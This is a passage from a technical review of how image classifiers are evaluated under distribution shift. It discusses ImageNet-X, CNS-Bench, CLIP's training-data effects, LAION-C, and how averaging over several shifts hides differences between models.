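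Djolonga and colleagues also compared two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with different methods of rescaling the signals between layers. The network with GroupNorm is more accurate on small objects, and the one with BatchNorm is more accurate on large objects. Accuracy on any single test set, including the standard one, therefore can't rank the two networks correctly for both sizes. If their standard accuracy is the same, adding one more number would not help. This is only one pair of networks, though, and Djolonga and colleagues offer it as an example for others to investigate.

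Pasted images also differ from photographs in unintended ways. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) treats the blending that all such composites share as something that can itself change a classifier's accuracy. This matters more when comparing SI-Score with ordinary photographs than when comparing positions, since the pasting is the same at every position.

### Hand-labelled variation in ordinary photographs

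*ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) labelled the 50,000 ordinary ImageNet test images instead of using artificial ones. Annotators compared each image with three typical images of its class, the ones a ResNet-50 classified correctly with the most confidence. They ticked which of 16 factors made the image different, such as pose, background, lighting, texture or an object in the way, and described the difference in their own words. Because annotators ticked pose and background for most images, the analysis uses one main factor per image, the ticked factor closest in meaning to the written description.

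Youbi Idrissi and colleagues examined 2,200 models and plotted the accuracy of 209 of them on each factor against overall accuracy. The 209 include convolutional networks, a few Transformers, models trained on extra data and models with robustness interventions. Models with similar overall accuracy had very similar accuracy on each factor. Nearly all did worse than their own average on images with unusual texture, shape or subcategory (such as a rare breed), on partly blocked objects, and on images with several objects. The robustness interventions did not significantly improve accuracy on individual factors. These results strongly support the claim that standard accuracy is enough, at least for variation that the standard test set already contains.

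Part of the agreement is automatic, however, because overall accuracy averages over the images for every factor. Pose, background, colour and pattern are the main factor for 84% of the images, so accuracy on these four could hardly move independently of the total. Pose alone accounts for 30%, so if two models have the same overall accuracy and one leads by 5 points on pose, it must trail by about 2 points on average on the other images.

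The rarest factors, by contrast, have too few images for a reliable estimate. Only 41 images have several objects as their main factor, so the sampling error on a model's accuracy is about 15 points either way. The most informative factors are in between, such as small objects (1,449 images), shape (675) and partial views (640). Each has enough images for a reasonable estimate, but few enough that a model could do much better on one of them without much change in its overall accuracy. The close agreement on these factors is therefore evidence for a single score.

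Wrong labels may explain some of the shared weaknesses. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues checked the original ImageNet labels against corrected ones from earlier work and found that, on each factor, the original labels were about as accurate as the best models. If images with unusual textures are mislabelled more often than others, all good models will appear weak on texture. The factor labels also contain errors, since only one person labelled each image.

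### Error ratios and the side effects of augmentation

Overall accuracy necessarily pulls up the accuracy on each factor, and Youbi Idrissi and colleagues acknowledge this. They therefore also calculate an error ratio,

R(k) = error rate on images with factor k / overall error rate.

A ratio of 1 for every factor would mean that no factor makes errors more likely. For a vision Transformer with 84% accuracy, the ratios for texture, blocked objects and subcategory lie between 2.02 and 2.11, so its error rate on these images is about 33%, compared with 16% overall. Broad groups of models have similar ratios. Models that first learned from unlabelled images are slightly better on seven factors, including texture and colour.

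The same factor can matter for some classes and not for others. Blocked objects are a problem for this Transformer when they are snakes or vessels, but not when they are clothing or household items. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which an image-editing model placed objects from 33 classes in 20 types of background. The accuracy of CLIP, a vision-language model, fell by 24 points on average, but the drop ranged from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. A single score for robustness to background therefore averages over very different results.

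Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s with different strengths of three augmentations, repeating each setting several times. Random cropping lowered the error ratio for pose and partial views but raised it for subcategory. Random colour changes lowered it for colour and brightness, and blurring lowered it for texture and subcategory, but both raised it for pose. They conclude that each augmentation harms robustness to some unrelated factor.

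The ratios don't quite support this conclusion. If p(k) is the share of images with main factor k, and images without a main factor form a group of their own, then

Σ p(k) · R(k) = 1.

The ratios always average to 1, so whenever one falls, another has to rise. Suppose half the images differ in colour and half in pose, and the error rate is 20% on both. An augmentation reduces it to 10% for colour and 18% for pose. Overall error is now 14%, and the ratio for pose has risen from 1 to 1.29, although the network makes fewer mistakes on pose than before. The experiment shows that augmentations help with some factors more than others, but we need the error rates themselves to tell whether colour changes make a network worse at handling pose.

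### Generated shifts of graded strength

These photographs all come from the ordinary test set, so none represents a distribution shift in the usual sense. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) instead applies 14 shifts to generated images at varying strengths. Eight change the style, for example to a cartoon, painting, tattoo or plush toy, and six add weather or atmospheric conditions, such as snow, fog or a sandstorm.

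The images come from Stable Diffusion, which produces a picture from a text description by removing noise step by step. For each of 100 ImageNet classes and each shift, Dünkel and colleagues trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that pushes the picture towards, say, a fox in heavy snow. If θ stands for the generator's own parameters and Δ for the adapter, the picture at strength s comes from a generator with parameters

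θ + s · Δ.

Strength runs from 0 to 2.5 in increments of 0.5. The adapter stays off for the first quarter of the noise-removal steps, which set the layout of the picture, so the same fox stays in the same place as the snow increases.

Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers. The models they compared keep the same order at every strength of the cartoon shift, but their order changes as the painting shift gets stronger. A standard vision Transformer loses less accuracy than the other architectures when the painting shift is weak, but more when it is strong. The order also changes with strength for some other shifts, and for the contrast corruption from ImageNet-C, which is made without an image generator.

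Their figures for individual models, averaged over all 14 shifts, show why strength matters. The table below gives the accuracy of three networks in per cent. The convolutional ConvNeXt-B and the large Transformer DeiT3-H learned from ImageNet alone, while DINOv2-B, also a Transformer, first learned from unlabelled images.

| Strength | ConvNeXt-B | DeiT3-H | DINOv2-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93 | 92 | 91 |
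| 0.5 | 93 | 92 | 91 |
| 1 | 92 | 91 | 91 |
| 1.5 | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| 2 | 85 | 86 | 87 |
| 2.5 | 79 | 81 | 82 |
| Mean | 88.5 | 88.5 | 88.5 |

All three models have the same mean, but ConvNeXt-B is the most accurate under weak shifts and the least accurate under strong ones. With 32,028 images at each strength, the differences under strong shifts are too large to be sampling error. ConvNeXt-B's one-point lead over DeiT3-H under weak shifts could partly come from rounding.

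A reversal like this contradicts the claim that standard accuracy determines accuracy under every shift, but the Gaussian model predicts it if one further quantity, r, also matters. In that model, r matters more as the shift grows stronger, so the network with higher standard accuracy is more accurate under a weak shift, and the one with higher r can be more accurate under a strong one. A change in the networks' order as the shift strengthens is therefore not evidence that robustness has several independent parts.

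The painting result is harder to explain this way because it concerns the loss of accuracy rather than accuracy itself. If r were all that mattered, the network that loses less accuracy under a weak shift should usually also lose less under a strong one. But the standard Transformer starts from a lower accuracy than the others, which complicates any comparison of losses. The test for a change of order is also lenient, because Dünkel and colleagues treat two models as tied only if their one-standard-error bars overlap. The bars of two equally good models would fail to overlap about 16% of the time if the models' errors were independent, though somewhat less often when they classify the same images.

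Across 16 ImageNet-trained models in this benchmark, standard accuracy is still significantly related to shifted accuracy for most shifts and strengths, with slopes between 0.5 and 2.5. Larger DeiT3 models generally lose less accuracy, but after adjusting for standard accuracy, size correlates negatively with shifted accuracy (−0.36). DeiT3-B has a lower relative corruption error than ConvNeXt-B (0.61 against 0.69), but the same adjustment puts ConvNeXt-B ahead.

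### Checking the generated images

An image generator may fail to draw what the prompt describes. If it adds too much snow to a picture of a fox, the fox may no longer be recognisable, and a classifier that misses it has not made a mistake. To measure how often this happens, Dünkel and colleagues asked 14 graduate students to label 2,700 difficult images from the snow and cartoon shifts, with two people checking each image. Before any automatic filtering, about 2% of the images at strength 1 and 29% at strength 2.5 no longer showed the class. Bad images are therefore most common at the strengths where the ranking of models changes.

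A filter checks how well each picture matches its description and how much its features have changed from the unshifted version. It catches 88% of the bad images and wrongly removes 12% of the good ones. A simpler filter that checks only the match between picture and text catches 90% of the bad images but removes 36% of the good ones. Most of those good images are difficult to classify, so removing them makes classifiers look more robust than they are. Of the 420,000 images generated, 192,168 remain in the benchmark.

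In a final check of 300 random images, people judged three to be bad, or 1% (95% confidence interval roughly 0.2 to 3%). The share is probably higher at the strongest setting. If 29% of the images at that setting are bad before filtering and the filter works at its average rates, about 5% of those that pass would still be bad, which is more than the differences between the networks in the table. Bad images lower every model's accuracy, so they would change the models' ranking only if some models were more likely than others to give the intended label anyway.

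The filter could also favour particular models. Dünkel and colleagues avoided networks trained on ImageNet so that the filter would not share the weaknesses of the models under test. But the filter uses features from CLIP and DINOv2, which the benchmark also tests. An image is more likely to pass the filter if its DINOv2 features changed little, and such images are probably easier for DINOv2. DINOv2's lead at strength 2.5 is therefore less trustworthy than DeiT3-H's.

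Some correctly drawn images still have ambiguous labels. A cartoon of a fox, for example, arguably fits both "fox" and "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. Many models fail suddenly on the cartoon shift at strength 1.5, and Dünkel and colleagues suggest that they may be predicting "comic book". People could clearly identify the shift in only 24% of the images at strength 1, compared with 84% at strength 2.5, so results at the weak end mostly reflect accuracy on unshifted generated images.

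Two comparisons with real images give mixed results. Training a ResNet-50 further on a mixture of generated and ordinary images raised its accuracy on ImageNet-R from 27.3% to 37.6% and lowered its accuracy on ordinary images by 2 points. The generated styles evidently share something with real renditions. For weather, Dünkel and colleagues used OOD-CV, a collection of real photographs sorted by type of shift. A ResNet-50 trained on the collection's ordinary images reached 68% accuracy on the real bad-weather photographs. On generated snow, fog and rain, its accuracy stayed near 95% up to a strength of 1.5, then declined but remained above 68%.

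Dünkel and colleagues attribute the difference to other problems in the real photographs, such as low quality and partly hidden objects. If so, the generated images isolate the weather, as intended. But the generated weather may also be milder than real weather, and the comparison can't separate these explanations. Dünkel and colleagues also acknowledge that the generator brings in biases from its own training data, so a failure on "snow" images is not always due to the snow.

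### Why ImageNet-X and CNS-Bench point in different directions

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measure different kinds of variation. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that the 16 factors are about equally common in the ImageNet training and test images. A model has therefore seen many dogs in unusual poses and many objects against unusual backgrounds, and training that improves its overall accuracy also improves its accuracy on these images. It has seen far fewer tattoos of dogs, so how well it handles them depends on which features it happened to rely on, which is hard to judge from its results on ordinary test images.

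The choice of models and statistics widens the difference between the two sets of results. ImageNet-X compares 209 models, from weak to strong, and tests whether accuracy on a factor follows overall accuracy. Small reversals between neighbouring models barely affect a trend over that range. CNS-Bench tests whether the order changes among a handful of modern architectures with similar accuracy, where a difference of one or two points can be enough to change it. Plotting the 209 models on the strongest painting shift, or ranking five similar models on each ImageNet-X factor, would probably make the results more alike.

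### Several shifts at once

Outside the laboratory, shifts rarely come one at a time. A wildlife camera moved to a new place photographs a new background and a different mix of animals. In experiments with coloured shapes and faces, Jeon and colleagues found that gains on one shift tend to carry over to others. They also combined their three kinds of shift. For example, every square in the training images might be red (a misleading correlation) while some background colours never appear (missing values). Each of the five controlled datasets has 33 settings, nine with a single shift and 24 with two or three.

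Most methods did worse under combined shifts, and worse still as the number of shifts grew, but the losses did not simply add up. A misleading correlation alone was harder than rare and missing values together, and adding either rare or missing values to the correlation caused almost no further loss. Jeon and colleagues made this comparison on two datasets where they could keep the training sets about the same size, so unequal amounts of data do not explain the result. A likely reason is that a network that recognises squares by their redness has learned little about shape, so it has little accuracy left to lose when the background changes too.

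Gains mostly carried over to the combinations. Augmentation improved on the plain ResNet-18 across single and combined shifts when training started from scratch. Some methods designed for one kind of shift also helped more widely. PnD, which targets misleading correlations, averaged 68.2% over all the controlled settings, compared with 62.4% for the plain network. L2D, which targets missing values, averaged 66.4%. Many other methods had little or no gain to carry over, including IRM (59.8%), which is meant for all three kinds of shift.

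PnD's advantage held up on average across many shifts, but it depended on the network's starting weights. When the networks began with weights pretrained on ImageNet, PnD averaged 77.7%, below the plain ResNet-18 at 81.5% and L2D at 82.6%.

The small datasets also limit how far these results apply to larger models. The controlled training sets in the main experiments have at most 1,600 images, and one has only 65 in the setting with a misleading correlation. A method that makes better use of scarce data would help under every shift, whether or not robustness is a single property. Jeon and colleagues compared training sets of three sizes for two of the datasets and found broadly similar trends, but even the largest, with 1,872 images, is tiny compared with ImageNet.

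Because misleading correlations dominate, a robustness score from one test set that combines many shifts would mostly reflect how well a model resists the hardest shift. Two models with the same score could still differ in how they handle the easier shifts separately.

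## Comparisons of training data: what models trained on web images change

A picture of an embroidered teapot is new to a network trained only on ImageNet's photographs, but probably not to one trained on hundreds of millions of web images. One robustness score could summarize the benefit of large, varied training data if such data raised accuracy under every shift, but if it helps mainly on the shifts it covers, the score will depend on which shifts the tester picks.

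### Instagram and the renditions

In 2020, Basart and colleagues tested a ResNeXt-101 with and without pretraining on about a billion Instagram images, whose hashtags served as labels. Pretraining cut its error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%. They call this an improvement of 37.5%, but the difference is 33.3 points. No augmentation they tried reduced the error nearly as much.

But Instagram contains many renditions, and Basart and colleagues could not examine the training images, so they could not tell whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for this network. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K had hardly helped. On the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, networks trained with DeepAugment and AugMix did better than the Instagram network, although they had learned from about a thousandth as many labelled images. Training on the billion Instagram images gave the best result on renditions, which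 those images probably included, but not on corruptions.

### More data, longer training and larger networks

The scaling experiments by Djolonga and colleagues give more support to a single robustness score. More images and longer training cut error by 20 to 30% on the shifted test sets, with the smallest gains on the YouTube-BB video frames. Replacing a ResNet-50 with a deeper and wider ResNet cut error by 5 to 20%, again with the smallest reduction on YouTube-BB.

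These are percentages of the original error, so equal percentages can mean very different absolute gains. A 25% cut lowers an error rate of 80% to 60%, but one of 20% only to 15%. More training did not always help. On the smaller subsets of ImageNet-21K, networks trained for 1.12 million steps did worse than networks trained for 457,000, probably because they had begun to memorise their training images.

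Claim (c) predicts improvement on every test set if scale raises the one extra quantity. Claim (b) also predicts it if scale just makes better classifiers, and error rates alone can't separate the two. The gains were much larger under shift than on ImageNet, which favours claim (c), but they may come from the different kinds of images in ImageNet-21K rather than the number of images. When Taori and colleagues trained models on less of ImageNet, the models stayed on the accuracy line.

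### How CLIP works, and where it gains

In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP drew attention to training data because it was far more robust on several natural shifts than any ImageNet model. CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned images from the web. The training objective, a contrastive loss, makes the two lists similar when an image and caption match and dissimilar when they don't.

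To use CLIP as a classifier, a user writes a short caption for each class, such as "a photo of a teapot". CLIP then picks the class whose caption best matches the image. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples from ImageNet.

Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, but the CLIP models lose only about 6, according to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. For other shifts, the gain depends heavily on the training images. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) evaluates CLIP models that other researchers had trained on two public collections. YFCC-15M holds 15 million Flickr images with titles or descriptions, and LAION holds images and captions from across the web. The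 table gives the effective robustness ρ of these models in percentage points, with ImageNet accuracy as standard accuracy.

| Test set | CLIP trained on YFCC | CLIP trained on LAION |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| ObjectNet | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.0 | 39.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 5.3 | 38.9 |

The LAION models are about a point ahead on the first two test sets and more than 30 points ahead on renditions and sketches. The columns are not strictly comparable, because Shi and colleagues fitted a separate baseline for each collection, and the LAION models probably learned from many more images. But such a large lead on two shifts, and almost none on the other two, suggests that LAION prepares models particularly well for art and drawings.

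The table is consistent with claim (c), since the LAION models lead on all four shifts. A closer comparison supports it less. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) lists the percentage accuracies of two CLIP models with the same architecture and about the same number of training images.

| Training images | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
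|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's collection | 63.4 | 56.0 | 44.1 | 31.4 | 69.2 | 42.3 |
| LAION-400M | 62.9 | 55.1 | 43.9 | 21.6 | 73.5 | 49.4 |

OpenAI's model and the LAION model are within a point of each other on ImageNet, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. OpenAI's model is 9.8 points ahead on ImageNet-A, while the LAION model is 7.1 points ahead on sketches and 4.2 on renditions. Sampling error is about a point at most. Even if each extra point of ImageNet accuracy came with 8 points on ImageNet-A, as it does for ImageNet models above the bend, the difference in standard accuracy would explain less than 4 of the 9.8 points. The order of two models matched for ImageNet accuracy therefore depends on the test set, which counts against all three single-score claims. The training images are the main known difference between the models, but OpenAI keeps its collection private, so nobody outside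 the company can check which images help on ImageNet-A.

### Five possible causes

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in several ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness* separates five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the captions used to name the classes, and the contrastive loss. Earlier experiments with random subsets had ruled out the number of images.

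To test the effect of captions in training, researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training images. They trained a small CLIP model on the images with this text, and the same image network on the images with ordinary class labels. On most of the shifts, both models followed the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from the text network of OpenAI's CLIP raised accuracy but not effective robustness. The experiment is limited because the caption-trained model reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and 2.7% on sketches, which left little room for a difference in robustness to appear.

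By contrast, a second experiment removed most of the language. The researchers first used SimCLR to train a network on the YFCC-15M images without their text. They then gave an image a class label if its title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. For example, a photograph captioned as the ruins of a church was labelled "church". Only 11% of the images received a label. After further training on these, the network reached 35.7% on ImageNet, against 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. Its average accuracy under distribution shift was 18.8%, against 19.9% for CLIP, and the two models had similar effective robustness.

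The remaining two candidates, caption wording and contrastive training, also failed to explain CLIP's robustness. In more than a hundred trials with different wordings for the class captions, some wordings raised ρ, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random answers would have the same effect. Three contrastive methods trained on ImageNet without text had little or no effective robustness. The remaining explanation is the kind of images CLIP was trained on. The paper attributes CLIP's robustness to a more diverse training distribution, but its experiments compare whole collections, so they don't separate diversity from other differences, such as how closely the images resemble the test sets.

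### Removing the look-alikes

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested that last possibility. They measured the similarity of two images by comparing the lists of numbers that a CLIP model computes for them. LAION-400M contained near-copies of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, while the ImageNet training set contained near-copies of only 0.04%. A CLIP model trained on LAION classified 35% of the sketches correctly when their closest match in LAION had a similarity of only 0.38, and up to 69% when LAION contained a near-copy.

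That correlation doesn't prove that the look-alikes cause the success, since common and easily recognised objects may simply have more look-alikes. So Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed them and trained again. They started with about 200 million LAION images, with duplicates taken out, and added the ImageNet training set. For each test image t, they then deleted every LAION image x with

s(t, x) > max s(t, z),

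where the maximum runs over all ImageNet training images z. Afterwards, no LAION image was closer to a test image than the closest ImageNet image was. They trained a new CLIP model for each test set. The accuracies in the table are percentages.

| Test set | Images deleted | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 50.2 | 44.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 72.9 | 69.5 |
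| ImageNet-A | 0.14 million | 23.3 | 23.0 |
| ObjectNet | 0.27 million | 44.0 | 43.7 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.27 million | 59.7 | 59.8 |

Only the accuracy losses on sketches and renditions are large enough to take seriously. ObjectNet accuracy varied by more than a point between the retrained models even when the deleted training images had been chosen for a different test set, so the smaller changes are probably noise.

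The look-alikes explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage. An ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy as the retrained CLIP, about 68%, would probably classify roughly 14% of the sketches correctly. The retrained CLIP classifies 44.8% correctly, so deleting the look-alikes reduced CLIP's advantage from about 36 points to about 31.

The procedure deletes the drawings closest to the test images but leaves many others, including drawings of other objects, so the result does not show that CLIP can recognise drawings without having seen any. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge this. To remove a whole style, they would need a nearly perfect detector for it, and they point out that even the boundaries of "sketch" are unclear. A tattoo or a small drawing on a mug, for example, might or might not count as one.

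In a further experiment, the researchers deleted images in bulk, starting with those most similar to one of the ImageNet-based test sets. Accuracy generally fell on the other ImageNet-based test sets too, but not on other tasks. Deleting the least similar images instead did almost no harm. The researchers could cut LAION to 100 million images, a quarter of its size, without lowering accuracy on the six ImageNet test sets they had used to choose which images to keep. A developer could therefore discard most of a model's training data without lowering its benchmark scores, even if the model got worse at other tasks.

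### A second standard accuracy

CLIP's effective robustness also depends on the test set used to measure its standard accuracy. The ImageNet test set comes from the same distribution as the data ImageNet models are trained on, but CLIP was trained on different data. CLIP's ImageNet accuracy is therefore also measured under distribution shift, and may understate how good a classifier CLIP is.

Shi and colleagues showed that the choice of reference test set can reverse a conclusion about which models are more robust. They compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test set. When they plotted ImageNetV2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models mostly lay above the ImageNet models and so looked more robust. When they plotted it against accuracy on a test set drawn from YFCC, the ImageNet models mostly lay above the YFCC models.

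Their remedy is a baseline with two standard accuracies, x and y, one for each source of training data:

β(x, y) = expit(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b).

Here expit is the inverse of the logit function, and w_x, w_y and b are fitted to many models. The accuracy line becomes a plane. Effective robustness is again the difference between actual and expected accuracy,

ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc₁(f), acc₂(f)).

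Suppose, as an invented example, that an ImageNet model scores 60% on ImageNet and 40% on a web test set, a web-trained model scores the reverse, and both score 50% under some shift. The web-trained model does surprisingly well for its ImageNet accuracy, and the ImageNet model does surprisingly well for its web accuracy. If the plane gives both accuracies equal weight and b is 0, the two logits cancel, so the expected accuracy is 50% and ρ is zero for both models.

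To apply the formula to LAION, Shi and colleagues built a LAION test set by matching captions to class names. They fitted the baseline to 107 models, of which 37 were trained on ImageNet, 14 on LAION and 56 on mixtures of the two. The table shows how well each baseline fits and the average ρ, in points, of the 14 LAION models.

| Test set | R², ImageNet accuracy only | R², both accuracies | ρ, ImageNet accuracy only | ρ, both accuracies |
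|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.42 | −0.03 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | 4.24 | 1.77 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | 9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | 8.71 | −1.10 |

Once both standard accuracies are taken into account, the LAION models' average advantage over the four shifts falls from 5.96 points to zero, and Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are no more robust than standard classifiers. The LAION models still have an advantage on ObjectNet and small deficits on renditions and sketches, although the models vary enough that these may not mean much. For the larger LAION models that Shi and colleagues downloaded and left out of the fit, ρ falls from 38.9 to −1.3 points on sketches, but only from 39.8 to 7.5 points on renditions.

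One could object that the second accuracy explains CLIP's advantage because it already includes that advantage. If LAION contains many drawings, so does a test set drawn from LAION, and a model's score on that test set partly measures how well it recognises drawings. Subtracting that score shows whether CLIP copes better with unfamiliar images than its training would suggest. But someone who needs a classifier for drawings cares about the accuracy itself, and CLIP's is much higher.

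The fits matter more than the zero for the single-score claims. ImageNet accuracy is almost enough to predict accuracy on ImageNetV2 but nearly useless on ImageNet-R, which requires a second number, so no single number can rank these 107 models on both shifts. Two numbers per model are nearly enough on all four shifts, which is roughly what claim (c) allows. But this could be expected, because the models differ mainly in how much they learned from each of two collections. A third collection with other strengths might require a third number, and Shi and colleagues note that their method could in principle include more.

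### What fine-tuning takes away

Developers often fine-tune CLIP by continuing its training on ImageNet's labelled images. This raises ImageNet accuracy, but Andreassen and colleagues, cited in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness*, found that effective robustness falls almost steadily as fine-tuning proceeds.

The robustness lost in fine-tuning seems to differ between shifts. Shi and colleagues pretrained CLIP models on LAION, then compared ordinary fine-tuning with WiSE-FT, which restores part of the original model by averaging its parameters from before and after fine-tuning. With ImageNet accuracy as the baseline, WiSE-FT gives a higher ρ than ordinary fine-tuning by 1.8 points on ImageNetV2, 5.6 on ObjectNet, 13.4 on sketches and 17.5 on renditions. For models pretrained on YFCC, the differences are much more even, between 1.8 and 6.5 points.

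These differences measure what averaging preserves, not the full loss from fine-tuning, and the results vary considerably from model to model. They still fit the rest of the evidence. LAION pretraining helps most on sketches and renditions, so a model can lose the most performance on those images when it trains on a collection without them.

### Distortions that the web lacks

The familiar benchmarks may no longer test what their makers intended. ImageNet-C's blur, noise and compression were new to networks trained on clean photographs, but the web is full of blurred, noisy and compressed images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, therefore designed six distortions that they thought unlikely to occur online:

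- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with another picture of similar colour.
- Vertical lines redraws the image as short line segments.
- Glitched displaces strips of the image and its colour channels.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.
- Geometric shapes covers the image with circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small patches of other photographs.

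Each distortion has five levels of intensity. The 131,040 images belong to 16 broad classes, such as "dog" and "boat", so guessing would give about 6% accuracy.

Li and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that LAION-C's images are less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C's. A search of LAION easily turned up images like those in ImageNet-C. By a standard measure of the distance between image collections, LAION-C is further from LAION (about 70) than ImageNet-C is (about 40). Models also do worse on LAION-C, but this is weak evidence, because an image can be difficult without being unfamiliar. The Stickers distortion, for example, hides between 66% and 92% of the object. Unfamiliar images can also be easy, since the best models get over 97% right on the luminance checkerboard, which they have probably never encountered.

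Li and colleagues ranked 40 models on LAION-C and ImageNet-C and found a Kendall's τ of 0.66 between the two rankings. If we ignore ties, about 83% of pairs of models are in the same order on both benchmarks. This is substantial agreement, but the other 17% are reversed even though both benchmarks consist of synthetic distortions.

The table gives the percentage accuracy of some of the models and of the best human participant in a laboratory test. EVA-G, EVA02-L and the two ViT-B networks are Transformers that their developers fine-tuned on ImageNet. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are chat models from 2024, so their results are weak evidence about the newest chat models.

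| Model | ImageNet | Mosaic | Lines | Glitched | Luminance | Shapes | Stickers | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 89.8 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| EVA02-L | 90.1 | 53.6 | 58.2 | 78.2 | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 66.8 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet-21K | 85.5 | 46.4 | 42.8 | 62.0 | 71.4 | 42.4 | 17.6 | 47.1 |
| ViT-B, LAION | 85.4 | 36.8 | 35.2 | 35.8 | 54.0 | 37.6 | 19.2 | 36.4 |
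| GPT-4o | not given | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | not given | 34.9 | 37.0 | 46.2 | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 50.2 |
| Best human | not given | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 55.2 |

EVA-G and EVA02-L are almost tied on ImageNet and on the LAION-C mean. EVA02-L is 5 to 7 points better on mosaics, lines and glitches, and EVA-G is 4 to 13 points better on the other three distortions. Among the chat models, GPT-4o is likewise ahead on the first three and Gemini on the last three. The best human also beats or roughly matches the best models on the first three but falls far behind on the rest. These are only two pairs of models, but the repeated pattern suggests that recognizing objects with scrambled contours and recognizing objects that are covered or unevenly lit are partly separate abilities.

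The figures for shapes and stickers may be unreliable. For another network, a large Transformer pretrained on LAION, the main results list 64% on shapes and 25% on stickers, but a breakdown by intensity in the same paper averages 12% and 45%. The reversals also appear on the luminance checkerboard, so they don't depend on these two columns.

The two ViT-B networks suggest that web data may not help everywhere. Their ImageNet accuracy is nearly the same, but the one pretrained on 14 million ImageNet-21K images beats the one pretrained on two billion LAION images on five of the six distortions, including by 26 points on glitched images. The training data may not be the reason, because the LAION network divides the image into larger patches, which could hurt it on fine-grained distortions, and fine-tuning on ImageNet may have made it less robust.

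Strong models still differ widely on these distortions. In the published results, ten models have at least 85% accuracy on ImageNet, and they lie within 5 points of one another on that test. Their accuracy ranges from 37% to 54% on mosaics, from 36% to 78% on glitched images, and from 54% to 99% on the luminance checkerboard. Neither LAION-C nor the ImageNet test sets in this section isolate a change of country, so we can't tell from these results whether web data help with geography. None of the augmentations that Basart and colleagues tried on shopfronts helped with that change.

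Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the large LAION Transformer on about 336,000 ImageNet training images with the six distortions applied. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on mosaics and from 51% to 94% on vertical lines, and fell by only 0.6 points on undistorted images. They ran this experiment to check that the distorted images were still recognisable, and they advise against training on LAION-C to improve a score. After fine-tuning, the distortions were no longer a shift for this network, so its accuracy on them no longer measured robustness to unfamiliar distortions. A robustness score therefore describes a model together with its training data. When developers keep those data private, as OpenAI did with CLIP, outsiders can measure the model's accuracy but can't tell how much of it reflects robustness.

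## Combined scores: what averages over several shifts keep and what they hide

EVA-G and EVA02-L have almost the same mean accuracy on LAION-C, although each is clearly ahead on three of the six distortions. EVA-G is the better choice for someone who expects partly covered objects, but the mean doesn't show this. People still combine results because they need to rank classifiers to choose one. Every way of combining them involves a choice about what matters, and readers can't identify that choice from the final number alone.

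### The weights in a mean

Let e_k be a model's error rate on shift k, and let w_k be the weight of that shift, with all the weights adding up to 1. The combined error is

w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w_K e_K.

If w_k is the fraction of images the classifier will process in use that have shift k, the weighted average is its expected error rate, which is usually what a buyer wants to know. A plain mean gives every test set the same weight, which is defensible if the conditions are about equally common, or if nobody knows how common they are and the tests cover them evenly.

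The results of Basart and colleagues show how much the weights can matter. On ImageNet-R, DeepAugment has an error rate of 57.8% and AugMix 58.9%. On French shopfronts, DeepAugment has 59.1% and AugMix 55.4%. The plain mean favours AugMix by 1.3 points. If ImageNet-R has weight w, DeepAugment comes out ahead only when

1.1w > 3.7(1 − w),

so w must be above 3.7/4.8, or about 77%. This compares two training methods, not two classifiers, because Basart and colleagues trained separate networks for the shopfronts. No single network has both of DeepAugment's error rates.

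The 77% break-even weight is uncertain. If the two networks' sampling errors are independent, DeepAugment's lead on ImageNet-R could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.9 points, which would put the break-even weight between 66% and 93%. Pooling all the images from both test sets would make the outcome depend on how many images each team happened to collect. ImageNet-R has 30,000 and the French set has 9,788, so ImageNet-R would get a weight of 75%, and AugMix would win by less than 0.1 points.

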